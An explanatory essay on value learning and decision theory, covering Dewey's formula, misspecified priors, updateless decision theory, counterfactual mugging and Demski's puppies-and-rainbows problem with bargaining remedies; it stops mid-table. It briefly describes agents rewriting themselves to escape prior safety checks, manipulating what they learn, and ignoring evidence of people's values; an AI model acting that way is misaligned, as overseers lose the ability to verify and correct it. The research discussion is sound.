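# Whether an agent can be trusted to learn human values: failures of value learning in decision theory, and proposed remedies

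## How an agent that learns values chooses its actions

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting artificial agents to do what people want. Designers give the agent a range of candidate accounts of what people value, rather than a finished goal, and the agent uses evidence (what people say, what they choose, when they step in and correct it) to work out which account is right. Each candidate is a *value hypothesis*, usually a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. A *value learner* is an agent that spreads probability over several value hypotheses and acts to do well according to whichever is true.

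The motive for value learning is distrust of handwritten goals. Soares writes in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would do what it was programmed to do, but the program might fit its programmers' intentions poorly. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning a complete utility function from human behaviour, adds that even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results, while machine learning is good at picking the correct hypothesis out of a vast space, given data. Whether anyone should trust the resulting agent depends on what it believes about human values and on the rule it uses to turn those beliefs into actions.

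### Expected utility when the utility function is uncertain

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each available action, the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the products. An action with a 60% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 40% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 6, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certain to produce an outcome worth 5.

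*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) collects the usual arguments for maximising expected utility. Representation theorems show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Dutch book arguments show that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But London and Mohseni point out that the most compelling of these arguments assume an agent with stable values, and a value learner starts without knowing which utility function it ought to maximise.

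Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a way round this. The starting point was reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises the reward signal it expects to receive. Dewey objected that maximising expected reward is not a human goal, so that a very capable reinforcement learner would often work at cross-purposes to people. The proposed replacement has a pool of utility functions and a probability for each one, given the history so far. The agent then chooses its action like this:

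best action = argmaxₐ Σₕ P(h | past, a) × [ Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

In the formula, h is a complete interaction history, meaning everything the agent does and observes from its first step to its last. U(h) is how good that history is if U is the right utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given all the evidence in h, including evidence the agent has not yet seen. The inner sum, Σᵤ, uses these probabilities to average U(h) over every utility function in the pool, which gives the history a score. The outer sum, Σₕ, adds the scores of all possible histories, each weighted by P(h | past, a), the probability that h comes about given what has already happened and that the agent now takes action a. Finally, argmaxₐ picks the action with the highest total.

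The inner sum produces one number for each history, so a value learner is mathematically still an ordinary maximiser with a single, elaborate utility function. All of its learning depends on P(U | h), the rule that determines which observations count as evidence for which values. The agent does not discover this rule; Dewey says the design works as long as people supply an idea of what constitutes evidence about the utility function. That condition is demanding, and several of the worst failures of value learning come from getting the rule wrong.

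(Scoring complete histories also raises a technical difficulty. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain, some hypotheses in an agent of this family predict only a first stretch of the history, and one common reading treats the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies.)

### Why the agent must use the values it will have later

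It matters that the formula uses P(U | h), the probability at the end of the history, rather than the agent's present probability. For example, a drone delivers a sandwich to its owner, who is equally likely to be at home or at the office. One value hypothesis gives 10 points for delivery to the home and none for delivery to the office, and the other does the reverse. The drone can check where the owner is, but it loses 1 point for doing so.

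Suppose the drone scores its plans by its present, half-and-half weights. Flying home and flying to the office are each worth 5 points. If the drone checks first, it still applies the half-and-half weights to whatever it does afterwards, so checking only subtracts 1 point, and "check, then deliver" scores 4. The drone therefore delivers without checking, and half the time the owner gets no food.

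Dewey's rule gives different scores. Suppose the drone checks, finds the owner at home and delivers there. At the end of that history the home hypothesis has probability 1, so the delivery scores 10, and the whole history scores 9 after subtracting 1 for checking. The history in which the owner turns out to be at the office also scores 9. Flying off without checking still scores 5, so the drone checks.

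This is a case of a general result that London and Mohseni trace to I. J. Good, who showed in 1967 that free information cannot lower an agent's expected utility, provided that the agent's choice does not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. London and Mohseni prove a companion theorem for agents that reflect on their own values. Such an agent takes its best option, splits it into more specific versions, works out how much it values each, and can then pick the best. It should expect to gain, because the expected maximum of several unequal quantities is higher than their expected average. The theorem assumes that the agent is uncertain about what reflection will turn up, and that its present valuation of an option equals the average valuation it expects to reach afterwards.

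Both results are reassuring about an agent's willingness to learn, with two reservations. First, the agent may be able to influence what it learns, and Armstrong (2015) warns in *Motivated Value Selection* that its earlier values can then affect how likely it is to manipulate the process. Second, "expected" in these theorems means expected according to the agent's own probabilities. If those probabilities exclude the truth, the agent can be right, given those probabilities, to expect a benefit from evidence that leads it further astray.

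### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A value learner starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. After each observation, it updates them using Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis and then rescaling the results to sum to one. The *hypothesis space* is the set of hypotheses that start above zero. The probability of any hypothesis outside this set stays at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. If the drone's owner is at the gym but the drone has no hypothesis that the owner is there, no amount of evidence will lead it to deliver the sandwich to the gym.

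The agent also needs a *human model*, an assumption about how people with given values would speak and act. Without one, the agent can't infer values from behaviour. For example, a machine might propose actions while a person watches and sometimes stops it. The machine considers two hypotheses equally likely: the person's values are easygoing, or they are strict. Under its human model, a person with easygoing values would stop it in 10% of trials and a person with strict values in 50%. The real person stops it in 35%.

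Every stop multiplies the odds in favour of the strict hypothesis by 5, which is 0.5 divided by 0.1. Every trial that passes without a stop multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. After 100 trials with 35 stops, the odds are

5³⁵ × (5/9)⁶⁵ ≈ 74,000,000

so the machine favours the strict hypothesis by more than 70 million to one. Both hypotheses are false. In fact the favoured one fits the data badly: if the person really stopped the machine half the time, 35 or fewer stops in 100 trials would happen less than twice in a thousand runs. A statistician would notice this and start looking for a better model. Bayes' rule has no such step, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another. Nor does further evidence help. At the true rate, each additional hundred trials multiplies the odds by another 70 million or so.

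In general, the probabilities settle on the closest hypothesis available, as measured by relative entropy (also called Kullback–Leibler divergence). This is how much worse a hypothesis predicts than the truth would, on average per observation and on a logarithmic scale. Here it is about 0.046 for the 50% hypothesis and 0.227 for the 10% one. The closest hypothesis by this measure may not be the closest in percentage points. The tipping point between the two hypotheses is near 27%, not at the midpoint of 30%, so a person who stopped the machine 28% of the time would be nearer to 10% but would still leave the machine certain of the 50% hypothesis.

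A tiny prior is a much smaller problem than a zero prior. If a third hypothesis, with the correct rate of 35%, starts with a probability of one in a million, its odds against the 50% hypothesis grow by nearly 5% per trial on average, and it becomes the more probable of the two after just under 300 trials.

The example does not yet show where the error lies. The person's values may be of a kind that is not on the machine's list. Or the person may be easygoing but nervous around machines, and so stop this one far more often than the human model allows. In that case the right value hypothesis was on the list, but the machine gave it a low probability because it misread the behaviour. A hypothesis space or a human model is *misspecified* if it does not contain the truth, so the term covers both faults. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, the essay's author argues that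 a machine needs a good model of people's mistakes to do better than people would by themselves, and that any such model, once hard-coded, may be wrong. Even the modest assumption that people are right about how they want their lives to go could be false.

Everitt and Hutter (2018) formalise this gap in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report they later replaced with a newer one. Their agent maximises expected utility under its own beliefs, which need not include the true environment. They define misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility function and the designer's, with the expectation taken over what happens in the true environment. An agent can therefore maximise its expected utility perfectly and still be badly misaligned. It cannot compute its misalignment, because it knows neither the true environment nor the designer's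 utility function.

One response is to use a prior that includes almost every possible environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gives some probability to every computable environment, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that under some assumptions it does reasonably well in all of them. However, this guarantee holds only for environments the prior includes, and no physical computer could run AIXI. A wide prior over environments also doesn't give the agent a correct model of humans.

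Another response is to replace the single probability distribution with a set of them. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes agents that choose the action with the highest worst-case expected utility across such a set. For the machine above, a set with every stopping rate from 10% to 50% would include the true 35%, but the drawback is that the machine would plan around whichever rate in that range was worst for it.

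### Agents that do not update

All the agents so far are *updateful*, meaning they revise their probabilities on the evidence and then maximise expected utility using the revised probabilities. An *updateless* agent instead chooses a *policy*, a complete rule that specifies what to do after each possible observation. It picks the policy that has the highest expected utility under its prior, and follows that policy whatever it observes.

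The standard version is updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai first set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Its later form, UDT 1.1, has this rule:

π* = argmax_π E[ u | the agent's policy is π ]

Here π stands for a policy, u for utility, and E for the expected value calculated with the prior. The asterisk marks the policy with the highest expected utility. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an algorithm that, before receiving any input, calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and stores the best one. When an input arrives, the algorithm looks up the matching output without changing the probabilities it used to choose the mapping.

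Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, also used the prior but chose each action separately, so an agent's choices could be poorly coordinated. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If a UDT 1.0 agent expects that it would have taken the $10 in that case, it takes the $10 in this one too. UDT 1.1 evaluates both choices together and always takes the $20.

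Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), persuades people to want such an agent. The version here uses smaller sums and comes from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

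An updateful agent refuses to pay because it knows that the coin came up heads, so it cannot get the $100 and would only lose $10. UDT pays because, before the flip, a policy of paying had an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10), while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. In Nesov's original version, where the payment is $100 and the prize is $10,000, the paying policy's advantage is $4,950.

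Nesov concedes that paying looks absurd once the coin has landed, and one reader asked why anybody would use an old prior when they have a better-informed posterior. The reply is that the agent learns from the observation which branch it is in, but its policy also affects the other branch through Omega's prediction. Another reader imagined a rival, No-mega, who gives money only to those who would have refused Omega. If No-mega also pays $100, paying Omega is the better policy only if the prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is below 9/29, or about 31%. This does not refute UDT, but it shows that the theory depends heavily on the prior, which has to be good enough to settle in advance whether to pay.

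The two leading updateful theories are causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. Agents of either kind refuse to pay Omega when the moment comes, but according to LessWrong, both would agree to pay if someone asked them early enough. An updateful agent that saw such a situation coming would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself so that its later self pays. If it did, people who had checked the original agent for safety would be dealing with a different one. A UDT agent has no such conflict with its later self, and Demski and colleagues prove versions of this claim under some strong assumptions.

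In simple cases, an agent that never updates can still learn someone's values. Suppose the drone can see where its owner is without losing points. Judged by the prior, always going home is worth 5 points, and so is always going to the office. Going to the owner's location is worth 10, and going to the other location is worth 0. The best policy by the prior is to go where the drone sees its owner, so the updateless drone behaves just as the updateful one does. Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) shows that this agreement can fail when the value hypotheses are *nosy*, meaning that each also assigns value to what happens in possible worlds where a different hypothesis is true.

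A value learner can therefore go wrong in two ways. It may fail to learn the right hypothesis, either because its hypothesis space doesn't include it or because a faulty human model leads it to misread the evidence, as happened to the machine that ended up 70 million to one in favour of a falsehood. Or it may have the right hypothesis and see overwhelming evidence for it, but still follow a policy that the hypothesis does not affect. This second fault is called an *ignored hypothesis*, and more data or a wider prior may not fix it, because the fault lies in the rule that turns beliefs into actions.

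## An updateless agent that sees the evidence and ignores it

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski uses a thought experiment about puppies and rainbows to show how an agent can ignore a value hypothesis that it has every reason to think true. The experiment starts from two beliefs that someone planning a superintelligent machine might hold: that it should use UDT, because an updateful machine would have reasons to rewrite itself, and that it should learn human values, because they are too complicated for people to write down. Demski uses "learning" broadly. Even a machine that trusts whatever people tell it they want counts, as long as it starts out unsure and makes observations that bear on the question. But UDT never revises its probabilities, so it is not obvious that a machine can both use UDT and learn values.

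UDT's supporters answer that it should behave like an updateful agent wherever that is best, as the updateless drone did with its owner's sandwich. Demski treats this as a common belief among them, not a theorem, because a proof would need further assumptions. The answer is right for only one of the thought experiment's two versions.

### The version in which the machine learns

Before building the machine, people have narrowed human values down to two equally likely possibilities, that humans value puppies or that they value rainbows. The machine can fill the universe with either. In rainbow-world, where humans value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies is worth nothing. In puppy-world, where humans value puppies, a universe full of puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to maximise, and one full of rainbows is worth nothing. Within three seconds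 of starting up, the machine can observe enough about people to know which world it is in.

It has four possible policies:

| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

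Learning wins easily, so a UDT machine makes what people value.

### The version in which it does not

The second version changes only what the hypotheses count. Both are now nosy, and fully so: each gives its favoured product the same value in the other world as at home. If people value rainbows, they value the rainbows that the machine makes in rainbow-world and also, just as much, any rainbows that it would have made in puppy-world. The scores become:

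| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The highest expected value now comes from always making rainbows, so UDT makes rainbows whatever it sees. In puppy-world, the machine learns within three seconds of starting up that people value puppies, and it still fills their universe with rainbows. The right hypothesis had a prior probability of 50%, and the machine correctly reads the conclusive evidence for it, but its policy doesn't depend on that evidence.

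Taken by itself, the choice of what to make in puppy-world favors rainbows under the prior. Making rainbows there adds 50 to the expected value (a 50% chance that people value rainbows, times 100), while making puppies adds 45 (a 50% chance that people value puppies, times 90). An updateful machine that had looked around would have replaced the two 50% weights with 0% and 100%, and compared 0 with 90.

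UDT also kept the 50% weights in the ordinary version, but they did no harm there. Under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows in puppy-world had no value, so making rainbows there scored 0, making puppies scored 45, and the machine made puppies. This worked because each hypothesis affected the score only through its own world, and without that separation the machine no longer learns.

### How values in one world can depend on another

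There is an obvious difficulty with all this: how can the score of one world depend on what happens in a different one?

*Geometric UDT* treats a world as a complete assignment of true or false to every proposition. A puppy-loving utility function could go through every location, check whether the proposition "there is a puppy here" is true, and return the total. Uncertainty about values then becomes a single larger utility function that first checks a fact about the world, what humans value, and counts puppies or rainbows accordingly. In this setup, the puppy count happens only in puppy-world and seems to have no access to rainbow-world.

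But some propositions that are true in puppy-world may be about rainbow-world. Demski calls these "windows to other worlds". Suppose somebody in puppy-world runs a detailed simulation of how things would have gone if people had valued rainbows, including what the machine would have made. A utility function that counts simulated puppies will then score puppy-world higher if the machine's policy is to make puppies in rainbow-world too. This can happen even if other possible worlds don't literally exist, because a good enough stand-in is sufficient.

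An agent in one world can care about the other even without a simulation of it. If mathematical statements are true or false, then mathematics contains a specification of both worlds, or an adequate approximation of them. The Game of Life, for example, is a simple grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules. A person who cares about what happens in it in the abstract, and not just when a copy is running on a screen, already has nosy values in this sense. In an earlier discussion, Demski added that this mostly doesn't matter, because an agent has no control over arbitrary computations. It matters for the few computations that are good models of the agent's other possible situations, since the agent's decisions determine how those turn out.

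The last route depends on the agent's beliefs and requires no unusual values. Suppose people in rainbow-world care only about rainbows in their own world, but Omega, the perfect predictor from counterfactual mugging, is there too. Omega simulates puppy-world, and if the machine makes rainbows there, Omega creates a second universe's worth of rainbows in rainbow-world. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 in rainbow-world, as in the nosy table, even though no hypothesis assigns any value to another world. This closely resembles counterfactual mugging, except that in the mugging the same set of values determines both the loss in one branch and the gain in the other. Here the people in puppy-world lose everything they value, and the only gain is rainbows, which they do not value at all.

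### Whether anyone has nosy values

*Geometric UDT* credits the discovery and the name, "nosy neighbors", to Alex Appel (known online as Diffractor), who raised it with Demski privately. In 2018, Demski publicly described a conversation with Appel about it and gave a different example. A UDT agent has some models of the world in which vegetarianism is right and some in which eating meat is right. A nosy vegetarian hypothesis counts the meat people eat in all of these worlds, while one that is not nosy counts only the meat people eat in worlds where vegetarianism is right.

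The forum user cousin_it was unconvinced and offered a parody in which someone thanks Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, then concludes that eating cows would have been wrong even if Zeus had revealed that they were unfeeling brutes. This reasoning seemed irrational to cousin_it, and not worth modelling. Another participant thought it was less irrational than it looked. If we looked into a mathematical universe whose inhabitants had decided that torture is good, we would not obviously be irrational to hope that a cosmic ray hits some agent there and reverses the sign of its utility function.

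cousin_it then suggested a way to make sense of the parody without nosy values. Replace Zeus with HAL, a computer that could malfunction. It is perfectly valid to say that eating cows would still be wrong if HAL had a glitch and reported that they have no feelings. To formalise this, one needs only two worlds, one where eating cows is acceptable and one where it isn't, and HAL's report is ordinary evidence about which of them is real.

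This works well when the disagreement is about a fact, such as whether cows have feelings, but the people in the torture example can approve of torture without being misinformed about anything. People's moral convictions often apply even to worlds where their own values are different. Most people who think slavery is wrong, for example, would say that it would still be wrong if they had grown up approving of it. This is close to Demski's 2025 description of a nosy hypothesis, which favours the same outcomes for people whether or not it describes their true values. In 2018, Demski took no firm position on whether nosiness was rational. It looked like behaviour nobody would want from a value learner, and the open question was how far it was inevitable when designers combine updatelessness with value learning.

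*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that UDT can fail to learn if its prior includes enough strange possibilities, such as worlds ruled by lizards with peculiar demands. In the discussion that followed, cousin_it could not see where updating was needed. In cousin_it's example, one envelope contains $100, another brings a loss of $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. A money-maximising UDT agent does the computation and opens the right envelope if it has time, and otherwise opens neither, all without updating.

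Demski replied by turning the envelopes into a problem about values. The ordinary version of puppies and rainbows represented cousin_it's argument, which did not cover the nosy version. cousin_it still wanted an example in which a nosy hypothesis made sense. Under such a hypothesis, the left envelope would contain the $100 even in the world where the right one does, and an AI unsure whether it values paperclips or staples would value paperclips even in the world where it values staples.

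In reply, Demski reworded the paperclip hypothesis to sound less contradictory: the actual AI values the production of paperclips in a world where a counterfactual version of it does not value them. Demski also argued that the case against UDT does not depend on nosy hypotheses making sense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning. Someone who thought nosy hypotheses always made sense, Demski said, might be quite happy with UDT and regard the whole problem as a series of counterfactual muggings.

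The second part is more important. UDT may be right to let nosy hypotheses influence what it does in every world if they are sensible. But if they are nonsense, UDT keeps acting on them at their original weight, while an updateful agent can discard them when the evidence goes against them. cousin_it's objection therefore makes UDT look worse, unless designers can keep such hypotheses out of the prior. A year later, *Geometric UDT* made the puppies and rainbows its motivating problem and cited a discussion with cousin_it as its particular inspiration.

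### How much nosiness it takes

Demski's two versions are extremes, with no concern for the other world in one and full concern in the other. Simple arithmetic fills in the cases between them. Let k be the value that each hypothesis gives to its product in the other world, as a fraction of the value it gives to the same product at home. Then

always make rainbows = ½ × (100 + 100k) = 50 + 50k

make what people value = ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95

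Always making rainbows is the best policy once k is above 0.9. The other two policies are never best for any k between 0 and 1. So at even odds, UDT stops learning only when the nosiness is nearly complete, which might suggest that the problem is a curiosity.

The figure of 0.9 depends on the particular numbers, though. It is the ratio of the two payoffs, 90 to 100. If a universe of puppies were worth only 50, UDT would ignore the puppy hypothesis as soon as k passed 0.5. The prior matters even more. If p is the prior probability that people value rainbows, the machine makes rainbows in both worlds when

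k > (1 − p) × 90 / (p × 100)

With a prior of 90% for rainbows, the threshold falls to 0.1. With 99% it is about 0.009, so the machine ignores the puppy hypothesis even if rainbow-lovers care about their own world a hundred times as much as about puppy-world. This is worrying because the truth about human values could easily start with a low probability in a broad prior. A low prior is a small handicap for an updateful agent, since enough evidence overcomes it, but it can handicap UDT permanently.

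The outcome also depends on which hypothesis is nosy. At even odds, if only the puppy hypothesis is fully nosy, always making puppies scores 90 and learning scores 95, so the machine learns. If only the rainbow hypothesis is fully nosy, always making rainbows scores 100 and learning scores 95. The machine then makes rainbows even in puppy-world, where people's values aren't nosy at all.

In the 2018 discussion Demski reported a reason for thinking that the damage has limits. It seemed plausible that nosiness "has some kind of balancing behavior which acts like probability", because a hypothesis that puts some of its concern on other worlds has less left for its own. To see what this would do, suppose that each hypothesis has a fixed amount of concern, and puts a share k on the other world and 1 − k on its own. Then

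make what people value = 95 × (1 − k)

always make rainbows = 50

make what people don't value = 95 × k

Always making puppies scores 45, so it is never the best policy. Learning is best when k is below 9/19 (about 0.47). Between 9/19 and 10/19 (about 0.53), the machine always makes rainbows. Above 10/19, the best policy is to make puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world, since each hypothesis assigns most of its value to the other world.

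When both hypotheses are equally nosy, the balancing doesn't narrow the range in which the trouble occurs. A fixed budget shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. A hypothesis at the threshold now puts 9/19 of its concern on the other world and 10/19 on its own, which means it still values the other world 0.9 times as much as its own.

The budget helps when only one hypothesis is nosy. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis divides its budget equally between the two worlds, while the puppy hypothesis puts its whole budget on puppy-world. Always making rainbows still scores 50, but learning scores 70: half of 50 from rainbow-world plus half of 90 from puppy-world. So the machine learns, whereas without a budget it would have made rainbows in both worlds. This protection fails if the prior favors rainbows heavily enough. With a 90% prior on rainbows,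 making rainbows in puppy-world adds 45 to the expected value, while making puppies there adds 9.

The 2018 suggestion is therefore partly right. A fixed budget stops a hypothesis from gaining influence just by counting more worlds, but it does not protect a hypothesis that began with a low probability. UDT also does not impose such a budget, so designers would have to put all the utility functions on a common scale themselves.

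### Whether ignoring the evidence is a mistake

One commenter on *Geometric UDT* accepted Demski's numbers and saw nothing wrong with the result. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which universe people are in, the commenter argued, there is no point in finding out, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. The commenter thought the machine looks wrong only because real people have some extra structure. They want to follow a good process that they trust to decide between puppies and rainbows, rather than assign probabilities to a fixed right answer, and a properly built AI would follow that process too. For people without this extra structure, the commenter thought updateless reasoning would be fine.

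Demski answered that "50% rainbows and 50% puppies" can mean two things. It may describe what people want, in which case the machine should maximise rainbows. Or it may describe their uncertainty about true values that they cannot yet state, in which case it is best for them if the machine maximises those values, whichever they are. The two meanings are easy to confuse in UDT, where probabilities feel like a measure of how much the agent cares about each branch, as Demski remarked elsewhere in the thread.

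The commenter then asked whether the result would still be rainbows if the numbers do describe uncertainty but both candidates for people's true values are nosy. In Demski's restatement of the worry, people would be just as happy to impose whatever they turn out to value on versions of themselves who value something else, so they expect no gain from a machine that adapts to them.

For Demski, the disagreement was about whether people should always maximise their explicit estimate of expected utility, or may instead choose what they know is better by their true values, even without knowing what those values are. The second approach resembles frequentist statistics, which assumes a true frequency in the population and looks for methods with guarantees that hold whatever that frequency is. Demski also mentioned another possible justification, Knightian uncertainty, which people can't express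 as a single probability, but did not rely on it.

The nosy table shows the limits of this kind of guarantee. If people value puppies, learning gives them 90 and the all-rainbow policy gives them 0. If they value rainbows, learning gives them 100 and the all-rainbow policy gives them 200. So learning is not better for every set of values people might have. Demski claimed that Geometric UDT, the bargaining proposal, is better whatever people's true values are, which is plausible because the comparison there is with an updateful machine. No policy can beat always making rainbows by the standards of people who want rainbows everywhere. Learning has a better worst case, 90 instead of 0, but its average is 5 points lower.

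The better worst case is an awkward argument for learning, because the reversed policy of making what people *don't* value gets exactly the same scores. Under full nosiness, puppy-lovers are as content with puppies in rainbow-world as with puppies at home. If human values were like that, it would be hard to say why a machine should pay attention to the people in front of it. Learning scores higher than the reversed policy as soon as people care slightly more about their own world, but UDT still makes rainbows. With k at 0.95, the all-rainbow policy scores 97.5, learning 95, and the reversed policy 90.25.

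Demski partly agreed with the commenter. In an earlier draft left beneath the reply, Demski argues that making rainbows maximises expected value but is an avoidable catastrophe if people in fact love puppies. Demski then concedes that the case for tying the machine's values to people's values assumes that the values are not nosy, and starts to look for another way to justify that assumption, but the draft ends mid-sentence.

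The commenter's conclusion follows if people would hold fully nosy values in either world and they endorse the prior. It is much weaker if only the rainbow hypothesis is nosy. The people in puppy-world then have no wish to impose anything on others, so nobody can tell them that they would have accepted the arrangement from the other side. They get nothing they value because the designers' prior included a false hypothesis that assigned value to what happens in their world. The agent's calculation is still correct given the prior, but a designer who wanted it to serve the people who actually exist would call the outcome a failure.

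### Keeping nosy values out of the machine

Another commenter proposed a "cheap fix", suggesting that the designers may have given the machine the wrong preferences. The designers told it to maximise, globally, whatever pattern of values it would find in the data, so an updateless machine averages over all the patterns it might have found. They should have told it to maximise the pattern locally, so that its outputs match the values it observes where it is. In the arithmetic above, this sets k to zero, and learning wins by 95 to 50.

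Demski's replies in the thread do not address this proposal, which deserves an answer because it targets the cause of the problem. Its weak point is the word "locally". A simulation of rainbow-world running on a computer in puppy-world is physically part of puppy-world, so a rule that counts everything in the machine's own world brings the nosiness back. Omega raises a harder problem. If the machine counts the effects of its choice on other branches through Omega's predictions, it can again end up making rainbows in puppy-world. If it ignores those effects, it will also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and the designers lose one of the main reasons for choosing UDT. The fix may still be worthwhile for someone who cares more about value learning than about Omega, but that person is close to wanting an updateful agent.

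Designers could also give every nosy hypothesis a prior probability of zero. Demski rejects this because human values may well be nosy, and the machine's hypothesis space would then exclude the truth. He suggested calling hypotheses that are not nosy "nice neighbors", but the name can mislead because, as a commenter pointed out, someone with such values wouldn't care if everyone around them were being tortured.

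How much value the exclusion would lose depends on what people care about. The loss is relatively small in the two-world example. If people hold fully nosy rainbow values and the machine can represent only the home-loving version, it learns that they like rainbows and fills their universe with them, which is worth 100 out of a possible 200. Puppy-lovers lose much more under the all-rainbow policy. But if people care a great deal about simulated minds, for example, the machine could leave out most of what they value. The exclusion also doesn't help with Omega, because there the dependence between worlds comes from the machine's beliefs and every utility function is already local. Demski's own remedy keeps the nosy hypotheses in the prior and changes how the machine chooses among policies, treating the choice as a bargain between the hypotheses.

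## Bargaining between value hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* proposes keeping the machine updateless but multiplying a policy's scores under the value hypotheses, instead of adding them as UDT does. With a sum, a large enough gain under one hypothesis can outweigh the loss of everything that is good according to another. This is much harder with a product, because a score near zero under any one hypothesis pulls down the whole result.

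### The rule

The designers start by splitting the machine's prior into separate hypotheses, H₁, H₂ and so on. They also pick a *default policy*, the one the machine follows if the hypotheses reach no agreement. Demski proposes using whatever an updateful agent would do. For every possible policy, the machine then works out how much better or worse than the default it is according to each hypothesis. It multiplies these gains together and adopts the policy with the largest product:

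π* = argmax_π Πᵢ [ E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b) ]

Here π_b is the default policy, E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis Hᵢ is true, and Πᵢ is the product over all the hypotheses. "Bargaining" is a figure of speech for a single calculation that the machine does before it sees any evidence.

The rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It applies to parties who could all gain from a deal but disagree about which deal to make. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) lists the four conditions that together single it out. Rescaling one party's utilities does not change the result. The result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal is better for one party without being worse for another. Parties in identical positions do equally well. Removing a deal that the parties would not have chosen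 does not change the result. The rule also favours even sharing, because gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12. Demski chose it "mostly out of habit" and is open to other solutions.

It matters that the bargain is over whole policies and comes before the evidence. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) models experts with different priors who see a dataset and then choose a treatment by Nash bargaining. Bargaining after seeing the data can leave the experts with a lower payoff in every state of the world than if they had agreed beforehand on how to use it.

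Demski also offers a weighted version, which raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's prior probability:

π* = argmax_π Πᵢ [ E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b) ]^P(Hᵢ)

### Puppies and rainbows again

In the fully nosy case, each hypothesis counts its product equally in both worlds. Let p be the share of puppy-world that the machine gives to puppies, and q the share of rainbow-world that it gives to puppies. The default is to make what people value, so p is 1 and q is 0, and the two hypotheses score 90 and 100. The gains over the default are

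puppy hypothesis: 90(p + q) − 90 = 90(p + q − 1)

rainbow hypothesis: 100(2 − p − q) − 100 = −100(p + q − 1)

and their product is −9000(p + q − 1)². This is never positive, and it reaches its maximum of zero when p + q = 1. UDT's choice, rainbows everywhere, has a product of −9000, so the machine no longer makes it. Learning is optimal, but so is its exact reverse, puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world, along with every mixture of the two. The rule stops the machine from ignoring the puppy hypothesis without giving it a reason to put the puppies where people want them.

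The tie disappears if people care even slightly more about their own world. Let k again be the value of the other world's output as a fraction of the value of the same output at home. The gains are then 90[kq − (1 − p)] for the puppy hypothesis and 100[k(1 − p) − q] for the rainbow hypothesis. If neither gain may be negative, then 1 − p ≤ kq and q ≤ k(1 − p), which together imply q ≤ k²q. When k is below 1, this requires q = 0 and therefore p = 1, so learning is the only solution.

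This argument requires that no hypothesis lose, but the formula doesn't include that condition. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive number. The fault appears even in the harmless version of the problem, which has no nosiness. If the machine makes what people *don't* value, the hypotheses lose 90 and 100, and −90 × −100 is 9000, which beats the zero from learning. Read literally, the formula therefore selects the worst possible action. The commenter thought an extra assumption would easily fix this, and the standard theory of bargaining supplies one. As *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes that theory, an agreement is a contender only if it leaves no party worse off than the default. The rest of this section assumes that condition.

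### When there is something to trade

In Demski's example, neither hypothesis can gain without a loss to the other, so the bargain only blocks a bad policy. Both can gain when the two worlds are suited to producing different things. Suppose puppy-world has room for 40 puppies or 100 rainbows, and rainbow-world has room for 90 puppies or 50 rainbows. Both hypotheses are fully nosy, and each assigns one point to every item it values.

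| Policy | Puppies in both worlds | Rainbows in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (default) | 40 | 50 |
| Make what people don't value | 90 | 100 |
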